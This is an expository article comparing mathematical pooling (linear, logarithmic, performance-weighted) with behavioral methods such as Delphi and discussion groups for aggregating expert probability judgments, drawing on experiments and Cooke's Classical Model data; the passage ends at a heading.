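# Mathematical versus behavioral aggregation of expert judgments

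## How formulas and discussion combine expert opinions

Governments, companies and researchers often ask several experts how likely an event is, and the experts often disagree. Decision-makers usually need one number, so someone has to combine the answers into a single probability.

In their 1999 review, *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis*, Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler divided the ways of combining expert opinions into mathematical and behavioral. Mathematical aggregation uses a formula to combine probabilities that the experts state separately. Behavioral aggregation has the experts exchange information or argue, so that they agree on a number or at least revise their own. Clemen and Winkler judged the two about equally accurate, with formulas slightly ahead, and noted that a procedure can use both, as many do. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in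 *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, list four protocols as the most widely applied. The classical method uses only a formula, which weights experts by their record on test questions, and the Sheffield method uses only discussion. In the other two, Delphi and the IDEA protocol, experts exchange views and their subsequent judgments are averaged.

### The linear and logarithmic pools

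The simplest formula is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average. If expert $i$ gives the event probability $p_i$ and carries weight $w_i$, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the pooled probability is

$$p_{\text{lin}} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n.$$

With equal weights, each $w_i$ is $1/n$.

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average. For each possible outcome, the analyst raises every expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results together, and then rescales so that the outcomes sum to one. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, prefers another description of the same rule. The odds of an event are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. For a yes-or-no event the logarithmic pool simply averages the experts' log-odds:

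$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{log}}}{1-p_{\text{log}}} = w_1\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \dots + w_n\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}.$$

Log-odds are a natural scale for opinions because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, becomes addition on that scale. Evidence of a given strength shifts the log-odds by the same amount wherever they start. For example, evidence that lowers a probability from 50% to 9% would lower a probability of 1% to about 0.1%.

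Suppose five experts put an event at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%.

| Expert | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| B | 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| C | 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| D | 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| E | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

The five probabilities add up to 76.1%, so their average, the equal-weight linear pool, is 15.2%. The median is 5%. The log-odds add up to −15.83 and average −3.17, or odds of about 1 to 23.7, so the equal-weight logarithmic pool of the same answers is about 4.0%.

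The gap comes from the extreme answers. Expert E alone contributes 10 of the linear pool's 15.2 percentage points, while Expert A contributes almost nothing. If A's answer fell to one in a million, the linear pool would still be 15.2%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 4.0% to 1.0%. If E's answer rose from 50% to 90%, the linear pool would rise to 23.2% and the logarithmic pool only to 6.1%. The median would stay at 5% in both cases. A single answer of zero makes the logarithmic pool zero whatever the other experts think, so *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) defines the rule only for experts who give every possibility a nonzero probability.

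Whether a rule should react so strongly to tiny probabilities depends on the evidence behind them. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed, so gives it 0.04% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A second expert has looked under the second bed and does the same. The linear pool gives the third bed just under 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, which is clearly better. In this example, the low probabilities are based on what the experts saw, but the logarithmic pool would react just as strongly to a 0.1% from a respondent who had no such evidence and only meant "very unlikely".

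Researchers can tell which number was better only by comparing it with outcomes, and they mostly use two measures, calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about a fifth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% occur. Experts can be badly calibrated. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, cite studies in which ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so as little as 65% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

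In the five-expert example, the logarithmic pool's forecast of 4.0% scores 0.002 if the event fails to happen and 0.92 if it happens. The linear pool's forecast of 15.2% scores 0.023 and 0.72. A single question gives very little evidence about which pool is better. Over many such questions, the logarithmic pool would score better if the events occurred less than about 9.6% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts, and the linear pool would score better if they occurred more often.

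### Marginalization and external Bayesianity

Statisticians and philosophers have also tried to choose between the rules without waiting for outcomes, by listing the properties a good rule should have and checking which rules have them.

Marginalization favors the linear pool. Under this property, an analyst who combines several outcomes into one should get the same answer whether she does so before or after pooling the opinions. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), give a case where the logarithmic pool fails. Rodrigo puts heavy rain at 1/6, light rain at 1/3 and no rain at 1/2, while Stefan puts them at 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Pooling all three outcomes logarithmically puts "no rain" at about 51.5%, although both men said 50%, whereas pooling only "rain" and "no rain" gives 50%. The linear pool gives 50% both ways. Dietrich and List note a practical benefit of marginalization, which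 is that nobody can shift the panel's probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda.

Critics reply that marginalization discards relevant information. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial possibility seriously, the man has good reason to ignore that professor's answer about where Nixon lives too. A rule that uses only the answers about residence can't discount the professor for this reason.

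The logarithmic pool has its own advantage, called external Bayesianity. When the whole panel learns the same new fact, the result is the same whether the experts update before the analyst pools their opinions or the analyst pools first and then updates. Suppose two experts put an event at 20% and 80%, and then see evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Updating multiplies each expert's odds by four, so the first goes to 50% and the second to 94.1%. The linear pool gives 72.1% if the experts update first. If the analyst pools first, it gives 50%, which the evidence then raises to 80%. The logarithmic pool gives 80% in either order, because the evidence adds the same amount to every expert's log-odds and therefore to their average.

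Dietrich and List defend the property by arguing that without it, someone who controls when information is disclosed can influence the panel's answer. Elkin and Pettigrew are less convinced. They imagine two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, and then the newspaper reports that it did. The one who expected the win now has the better record and arguably deserves more weight, but external Bayesianity, as they read it, leaves the weights unchanged. Under a theorem Howard Raiffa published in 1968, the right adjustment for the linear pool is to multiply each expert's old weight by the probability that expert had given to the evidence, then rescale the weights. In the earlier example, this shifts the weights from 50–50 to 32–68, and the linear pool of the updated opinions becomes exactly 80%. The linear pool can therefore handle new evidence consistently,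 provided someone keeps track of how probable each expert had considered that evidence.

Albert Madansky showed in 1964 that a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if one expert holds all the weight. Around 1980, János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved that with three or more possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy marginalization and preserve unanimity, meaning that the pool matches the experts when they all agree. In such cases, no formula can have all three properties unless it follows a single expert.

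Linear and logarithmic pools can also both violate the plausible requirement that events every expert considers independent remain independent after pooling. If one expert gives each of two events a 10% probability, another gives each 90%, and both consider the events independent, an equally weighted linear pool gives each event 50%. Independence would then require a 25% probability of both events happening, but pooling the experts' joint probabilities of 1% and 81% gives 41%. Any non-dictatorial logarithmic pool also violates independence in some cases.

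Dennis Lindley, and later Christian Genest and James Zidek, thought this conflict mattered little. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports their view that a pool is not any one person's belief and need not behave like one. The conflict also disappears for a single yes-or-no question. The theorem about linear pools requires at least three outcomes, and with only two there are no outcomes to merge, so the logarithmic pool satisfies all three conditions. The conflict arises when experts spread probability over many outcomes, such as the year in which something will happen.

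Formulas can also be vulnerable to strategic misreporting. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves that an externally Bayesian pool cannot be strategy-proof, as the paper defines it, if it also meets a short list of other conditions, including unanimity and equal treatment of experts. In the five-expert example, Expert A can misreport by adding more zeros after the decimal point, which alone can cut the logarithmic pool's probability by three quarters.

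### Shared evidence and shared error

Both pools are averages, and averaging is sometimes wrong. In an example from Neyman, a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and two experts must forecast tomorrow's toss. Each has seen the coin land heads once, so each says 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the right combined answer is 2/3. If they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice and the right answer is 3/4, higher than either expert's figure. Forecasters adjust for this by extremizing, which means moving the pooled result further from the starting probability. The less the experts' evidence overlaps, the further they move it.

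Dietrich and List conclude from cases like this that geometric averaging suits experts who have all seen the same information but interpret it differently. Multiplication, which adds up the experts' evidence, suits those with entirely separate information. Dietrich and List defend the linear pool only on procedural grounds, as a fair representation of what the members think. However, multiplying the two coin-watchers' probabilities gives 4/5, which is too high. Both tosses provide evidence about tomorrow's toss only through the same unknown bias, so their evidence partly overlaps.

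In the Bayesian alternative, a decision maker starts with a prior probability and treats the experts' answers as data. The decision maker estimates how likely the experts were to give these answers if the event is coming and how likely if it is not, then uses the ratio to update the prior with Bayes' rule. Those two likelihoods are hard to estimate. Suppose the five experts all started at 50% and each then updated correctly on separate evidence. Combining their evidence gives a probability of about 1 in 7.5 million. If they all started at 5%, the same answers give 1.7%. Hardly anyone would act on the first number, and the second depends just as heavily on the assumed starting point.

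*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls the Bayesian approach hard to apply and, in its general form, computationally intractable. Wilson and colleagues add that it has rarely been used outside academic research because nobody had developed a workable procedure for questioning experts with it. They propose combining it with Delphi, using a model that groups experts by the reasons they give and assumes that errors are more correlated within groups than between them. On 45 past studies from a database at Delft University of Technology, the model scored better than equal weighting and the classical method.

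Correlated error also limits how much a larger panel can help. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. The simplest case takes one line of algebra. Let $n$ experts make errors that center on zero, all with variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the experts' average is $\sigma^2[1+(n-1)r]/n$. For $m$ independent experts it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

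$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Ten experts at $r = 0.5$ are equivalent to $10/5.5$, or about 1.8, independent experts. A thousand would be equivalent to slightly less than two, because $m$ cannot exceed $1/r$.

Real experts often make similar judgments. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among doctors and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Where these figures describe the judgments themselves, they can't simply be used as $r$, because experts who all track the truth will correlate for that reason too. Still, shared training and data do produce shared mistakes. Robin Hogarth worked out in 1978 that adding a panelist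 who thinks differently from the rest can help more than adding one who is individually more accurate. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared panels' answers with values that later became known and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel did.

### Open discussion, the Nominal Group Technique and Delphi

Discussion can avoid some of this guesswork. Two experts who talk may find they both rely on the same survey and should count it once. Another may know of a result the others missed or notice that half the panel misread the question. In Dietrich and List's terms, deliberation turns private information into shared information, and once everyone has the same information, averaging becomes a reasonable final step. The three common procedures differ mainly in how much contact they allow between experts.

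In open group discussion, a chair poses the question and the experts talk until they settle on a number or take a vote. The Sheffield method is a more disciplined version led by a trained facilitator. The experts agree on the probabilities that a "rational impartial observer" would hold after listening to them, so they don't have to claim the result as their personal view. Wilson and colleagues list domination by a few vocal members, deference to rank, and groupthink as risks of meetings, and add that such workshops can take days when there are many quantities to judge. Conformity is hard to notice, because a member who privately believes 2% may hear three colleagues say 20% and report 15%. Groups can also polarize, meaning that a group that already leans one way tends to lean further after discussion. The extra confidence can be justified if members bring separate evidence, as with the two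 coin tosses, but not if they only repeat the same arguments to each other.

The Nominal Group Technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, keeps the meeting but controls who speaks when. For a probability question, the members generally start by writing down their estimates and reasons in silence. Each then presents in turn while a facilitator records everything where all can see it. The group discusses the entries one by one, mainly to clarify them. Finally, the members write down new estimates in private and the facilitator averages these. Because the members write their first estimates before anyone speaks, those estimates don't depend on who speaks first. Keeping the final estimates private lets a member disagree without having to defend it aloud.

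Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation devised in the 1950s, does away with the meeting. Wilson and colleagues describe the version for probabilities:

1. The organizers choose and train the experts and send them all the same file of evidence.
2. Each expert privately gives a probability with written reasons, usually through an online form.
3. The organizers circulate every answer and every set of reasons without names.
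4. The experts read these and may revise. The cycle repeats until no one changes an answer or a preset number of rounds is over, typically two or three.
5. The organizers combine the final answers, as a rule with an equal-weight linear pool.

The last step is needed because Delphi panels rarely agree fully, although their answers usually draw closer over the rounds. Most textbooks class Delphi as behavioral aggregation, but because it ends in a formula, everything above about means and extreme answers applies to it. Anonymity protects junior members from senior ones, but it also limits the exchange, since an expert who finds another's reasoning odd cannot just ask about it. Anonymity also reduces conformity without eliminating it. People who see that they are far from the rest of the panel may move toward the middle simply because it is the middle, and the organizers will see the same narrowing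 as if the written reasons had persuaded them.

Suppose discussion among ten experts raises the correlation of their errors from 0.3 to 0.6. By the formula for correlated errors, discussion must also cut the variance of each expert's error by about 42% to keep the panel's average as accurate as before.

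## Laboratory comparisons of formulas and discussion

Only experiments can show whether discussion improves people's estimates by that much. In most of them, people answer a question alone, then interact in some way and answer again. The experimenter compares the group's answer with the plain average of its members' first answers. Psychologists call that average a "statistical" or "staticized" group, although it involves no interaction.

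### The experiments behind the 1999 review

Unlike most later experimenters, Seaver (1978) tested probabilities directly in *Assessing probability with multiple individuals*. Student groups answered almanac questions after several kinds of interaction, including open discussion, the Nominal Group Technique and Delphi, and Seaver compared their probabilities with the results of several formulas. He judged the probabilities by their calibration, by scoring rules of the same family as the Brier score, and by their extremeness, meaning how close they came to 0 or 1. According to Clemen and Winkler, interaction did not improve on the averaged probabilities, but the participants were more satisfied with it.

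Janet Sniezek's 1989 experiment on sales forecasting had the opposite result. Groups of five undergraduates received 14 months of sales figures for a campus store and predicted the next month's. Each member first made a forecast alone, and then the group used one of four methods. "Consensus" groups talked until they agreed. "Dialectic" groups saw their average forecast and listed reasons why sales might be higher or lower. "Dictator" groups chose their best member and submitted that person's forecast. The remaining groups used Delphi. Collins reports in *Improving deliberation* that all four methods had slightly lower errors than the average of the members' first forecasts. The improvement was 7.5% for dictator groups, 2.3% for Delphi, 1.3% for dialectic and 0.8% for consensus.

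However, the dictator result is weak evidence for discussion. The chosen members changed their forecasts after talking to the group, always toward the group's average, and their error rose by 8.5%. The gain came from picking the right person, which is equivalent to giving one expert all the weight in a linear pool. The simulations in *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) fit this interpretation. Groups did well when the most skilled members had the most influence, and averaging did better when the members were about equally skilled.

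Clemen and Winkler cite two more experiments with conflicting results. Rohrbaugh (1979) found that groups did better than averaged individual judgments, while Lawrence, Edmundson and O'Connor (1986) found that the formula did better for time-series forecasts.

Hill's 1982 review of fifty years of research, as summarized by Collins in *Group deliberation*, found that groups were typically about as accurate as their second-best member. An average can easily do better. If five members' estimates are off by −25, −10, +5, +12 and +20, the second-best member is off by 10 and the average by only 0.4. Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie concluded in 1997 that a simple average of the members' judgments tends to be more accurate than the judgment the group agrees on.

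Gigone and Hastie did find an exception in a 1994 experiment by Patricia Reagan-Cirincione. Groups that had a facilitator, computer support and feedback on how each member was weighing the evidence beat the average of their members' judgments. Gigone and Hastie thought groups had the best chance on complex tasks, where members have to pool different information and discard what is wrong, but few laboratory tasks are like that.

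Clemen and Winkler concluded from this record that formulas slightly outperform discussion. They also found that simple averages do well, and that more complicated formulas sometimes do better but can fail badly. They warned that these were only tendencies across very different studies, most of which involved no real decision. Nobody had compared the methods using carefully chosen experts who put serious work into structuring the problem and assessing the probabilities, which is the comparison a risk analyst would want.

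### Delphi against meetings and averages

The record for Delphi looks better. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi did better than a statistical group in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They found no consistent evidence that it outperformed other structured procedures.

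The 12–2 result is compatible with Gigone and Hastie's findings. Delphi normally ends with an average, so these studies compared an average of revised answers with an average of first answers. They suggest that letting people revise their answers is useful, but not that a negotiated agreement beats a formula. Counting wins also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one.

The smaller count, against discussion groups, is fragile. When Graefe and Armstrong dropped two studies that did not measure accuracy on quantitative judgments, three wins, one loss and two ties remained. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, notes that there were few validation studies and that these often left out important details about how the experimenters ran them.

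Many laboratory versions of Delphi showed participants only a summary of the numbers, whereas the original method also circulated reasons. Rowe and Wright's review describes a 1974 experiment by Roger Best in which groups that saw reasons as well as the median and range were more accurate on one of two questions. In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, people who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to be for the better. Rowe and Wright later advised organizers to send panelists everyone's reasons along with the mean or median.

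Belton, Wright and colleagues say in *Delphi with feedback of rationales* that written reasons have since become much more common, partly because online tools make them easier to collect. They put 252 people through simulated panels of 7 to 19 members and found no evidence that reading the reasons overloaded them. They also cite research showing that when many panelists drop out, those with dissenting views are more likely to leave. A panel can therefore appear to converge partly because dissenters have left.

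Delphi works best when less informed participants change their answers and better informed ones keep theirs. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports a laboratory test of a Delphi variant in which most of the learning came from participants who were willing to say they were undecided. The groups did badly on "tricky" questions, which people tend to answer confidently but wrongly. On such questions, the participants who keep their answers are often the ones who are wrong.

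Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, tested the four methods on the same task. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay according to the true answer, and the final price serves as the group's estimate. Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method, and asked ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. For one question, the students were told that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or older in 1900 and had to estimate the figure for 2000.

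On average, Delphi was off by 5.62 percentage points, the Nominal Group Technique by 5.92, prediction markets by 7.07 and ordinary meetings by 7.21. This order was close to what eight specialists had predicted, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only method that significantly beat the average of its members' first answers over all ten questions.

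The students' preferences did not match the accuracy scores. They rated the Nominal Group Technique best on most measures and generally preferred ordinary meetings, the least accurate method, to Delphi. Yet members of ordinary meetings had the least confidence in their group's answers, and Delphi participants had the most. Graefe and Armstrong suspected that people in the meetings knew some members had held information back.

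Earlier experiments on probability judgments had equally mixed results. Graefe and Armstrong cite a 1973 experiment by David Gustafson and colleagues in which groups that estimated, talked and estimated again did better than groups that used open discussion or Delphi. Gregory Fischer compared the same kinds of procedures in 1981 and found no differences.

### Why the crowd experiments disagree

More recent experimenters have used larger crowds, and their main results seem to conflict. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students were in groups of 12, sat in separate cubicles, and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They earned money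 for accurate estimates and could not talk or give reasons.

When students saw other people's numbers, their estimates converged, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to interpret this. If $x_i$ is each person's estimate, $\bar{x}$ the average and $\theta$ the truth, then

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

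The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their estimates. If the spread shrinks while the error of the average stays the same, the members' average squared error must have fallen by the same amount. The students therefore learned from one another, but their average estimate was equally accurate before and after.

A decision-maker who took the students' agreement and confidence as signs of accuracy would have been misled. To capture the truth, an observer had to include about one more estimate on each side of the middle than in groups that saw nothing. The students also became more confident, although their collective answer had not improved.

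Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, also let people exchange only numbers, but found that this could help. They randomly assigned participants to a control group, a decentralized network in which everyone saw the same number of other people's estimates, or a centralized network in which everyone saw the estimate of one central person. The decentralized groups became more accurate because people with better first estimates revised less, which drew the others toward them. The centralized groups improved only if the central person pulled the average toward the truth.

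Lorenz and colleagues saw no such gain partly because they measured accuracy with the geometric mean, which was already fairly close to the truth and left less room for improvement. The guesses about murders had a geometric mean of 174 and an arithmetic mean of 838, and the true number was 198. Even so, the collective error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. Network structure can't explain the lack of a similar gain, since none of their students held a central position either.

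In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of discussion at a live event. First, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, and each group had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Answers to the questions that nobody had discussed improved by less than 3%, so reconsidering alone doesn't explain the gain.

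This result supports combining discussion with averaging. One group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers, and the advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of three or more groups. Discussion made answers within a group more alike but pushed different groups' answers further apart, so one group's shared errors could cancel out another's. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of every first answer in the auditorium. Averaging the final private answers was also more accurate overall than averaging the group answers, which supports letting people talk and then asking them again in private.

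Beating the mean may not show much, because a few very high guesses can distort it. Navajas and colleagues partly addressed this objection by simulating seven simple rules, including the median, that groups could have used to combine their members' first answers. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the seven rules. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together. More recently, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reported that human judges in groups of three or four corrected their judgments through debate.

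Discussion does not always help, though. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, randomly assigned 4,000 people to groups of 20 that spent three minutes either chatting or exchanging only numbers. Discussion improved the group's average in 54% of trials and number exchange did so in 45%, but neither rate was clearly different from 50%.

Discussion improved the average more often when most of the first estimates were on the same side of it as the truth. Suppose five people guess 100, 120, 150, 180 and 950, which average 300. If the truth is 200, four of the five are on the same side of the average as the truth, so whoever dominates the conversation will probably pull the average the right way. If the truth is 400, only one is. In the experiment, discussion improved the average in 69% of trials when most members were on the truth's side and in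 40% when most were on the other side. When members exchanged numbers instead of talking, the position of the majority made little difference.

The person who sent the most messages had a strong influence. Groups were much more likely to improve when that person's first estimate was on the same side of the average as the truth, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát recommend having everyone contribute equally, or splitting a large group into small overlapping ones.

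Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found a related pattern when they reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few initial estimates were extremely high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because a randomly chosen influential member is unlikely to have made one of those estimates. Without such extreme estimates, equal influence worked better.

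### Students, almanac questions and the simple average

It is hard to know how far these results apply to expert panels. Graefe and Armstrong point out that their students had no bosses in the room, which probably made meetings look better than they would in an organization. But the students also had little separate knowledge to share, which probably made every kind of interaction look less useful. Specialists who each know a different part of a problem have more to gain from talking, but they also have more to lose from it if one of them controls the others' funding.

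The questions used in these experiments also make the results harder to apply to forecasts. Graefe and Armstrong cite work by George Wright and Peter Ayton suggesting that findings about calibration on general-knowledge questions do not carry over to forecasts. Most of the crowd experiments also asked for quantities with no upper limit, where one person's guess can be a thousand times too high. A probability can't exceed 100%, so a single careless answer can distort the mean less. An organizer who asks about a one-time future event cannot tell which side of the average the truth is on, so the best predictor of whether discussion will help is unavailable when the organizer has to choose a method.

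Finally, the experiments usually compared discussion with an equal-weight average of first answers. A group that only matches that average might still be less accurate than a formula that gives more weight to people with better records, or one that corrects for shared evidence. It might also be less accurate than an average of its own members' private answers after the discussion, as the groups in the auditorium were.

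## Results from working expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Professional panels and forecasting tournaments come closer to the comparison that Clemen and Winkler wanted. The participants usually know the subject, and the questions concern measurements in their own field or future events. But the designs are often weaker, because organizers rarely assign experts to methods at random. Much of the evidence therefore comes from reanalyzing answers a panel gave under a single procedure.

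### Cooke's Classical Model

The largest body of data on professional panels comes from studies that used the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. It is a linear pool with performance weights, so experts who did better on questions with known answers count for more. Cooke and Goossens, in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, describe the procedure, which is mainly for uncertain quantities rather than yes-or-no events:

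1. The analyst prepares seed questions, usually about ten. These come from the experts' field, and the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't.
2. For every seed question and every question of real interest, each expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one (the median) and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
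3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score and an information score, based on the seed questions.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives zero weight to experts whose calibration is below a cutoff, and rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to one.
5. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for the questions of interest.

Cooke and Goossens take seed questions from the experts' field because performance on almanac questions does not predict performance in that field. For example, one panel on foodborne illness had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

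To calculate calibration, the analyst uses the four ranges that the expert's three numbers create, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Let $p_k$ be these probabilities and $s_k$ the share of the $N$ seed answers that actually fell in each range. The mismatch is

$$2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

The mismatch is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst approximates this probability with a chi-square distribution.

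Suppose a cautious expert's 90% ranges contain all ten seed answers, with five above the expert's medians and five below. The mismatch is 2.1 and the calibration score is about 0.55. For an overconfident expert, three answers fall below the ranges, three fall above them, and the other four are split evenly around the medians, which gives a mismatch of 15.0 and a score of about 0.002. If the two experts have equal information scores, the cautious one gets about 300 times as much weight.

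The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, compared with a standard spread-out distribution over the range of the panel's answers. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. Cooke (2022) notes in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. An expert therefore can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

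Analysts usually choose the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast the highest combined score (its calibration score multiplied by its information score). According to Cooke, this typically gives weight to only one or two experts. The result can be close to picking the best expert, but by a rule that everyone can check.

### The dispute over performance weights

Cooke reports that performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 53 of 58 studies. This is weak evidence, because the analysts tested the weights on the same seed questions they used to set them, and chose the cutoff to maximize that score.

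A fairer test sets the weights on some seed questions and scores the forecasts on the others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies, using 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

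The advantage of performance weights came from narrower distributions, not better calibration. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights. Whether performance weights are better therefore depends partly on how much a decision-maker values precision. Performance weights helped most in panels with an outstanding member. They roughly doubled the combined score when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and raised it by about 20% otherwise.

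Other researchers had found less advantage from performance weights. Robert Clemen held out one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that the weights performed better in nine, a result that was not statistically significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies in 2008, but no significant advantage when they expanded the sample to 40 in 2009.

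Colson and Cooke reply that holding out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight and the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tails from the record, the expert who favors heads gets four times the other's weight, and the pooled probability of heads rises to 68%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the missing toss, which came up tails, an outcome the forecast gave only a 32% chance. Each removal shifts weight toward the expert who gave the missing result the lower probability.

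The bias in this example is real, and it is caused by real instability in the weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them received anywhere from none to all of the weight, depending on the set. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe have argued that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated. Cooke accepts that ten can reveal only large differences, but replies that these are common. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies would fail a conventional statistical test of calibration.

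Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times and compared the real panel's average calibration score with the scrambled panels' averages. If the differences were luck, the real average should exceed 95% of the scrambled ones in about two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This result does not justify their inference that equal weights cannot be as good as performance weights. Equal weighting can do as well even when experts differ in skill, because averaging cancels errors and a short test measures skill imprecisely.

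### Pooling distributions and averaging point estimates

Analysts who want a single best estimate of a quantity often average the experts' medians. Cooke and colleagues compared this with pooling the experts' whole distributions and taking the median of the result. Across 570 predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from pooling with equal weights and 1.65 times the error from pooling with performance weights. These ratios imply that pooling with equal weights produced only about 13% more error than pooling with performance weights, so most of the gain came from asking experts for distributions and pooling them rather than from weighting experts by performance.

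On the salmonella question, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both pooled distributions were close to the true value of 200. A few very high estimates can pull up an average of medians, but in a pooled distribution they only add some probability at the high end.

Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges can hide their disagreement. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and lies outside both. Pooling the distributions gives a wide range that reflects the disagreement.

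In the 2025 paper, Cooke examined 40 panels that each had at least ten experts and ten seed questions. Larger panels tended to have better calibrated members but larger percentage errors when the analyst averaged their medians. Both relationships were weak. Cooke attributes the larger errors to very fat tails. Huge errors are common enough to keep the average from settling down as the number of forecasts grows, so adding experts adds chances of an enormous mistake. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), Cooke concludes that analysts should not aggregate point estimates at all.

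That advice applies to quantities with no upper limit, such as costs or the number of years until an event. A probability for a yes-or-no event is a complete distribution over two outcomes, so averaging such probabilities is the same as pooling distributions.

### The Classical Model and SHELF

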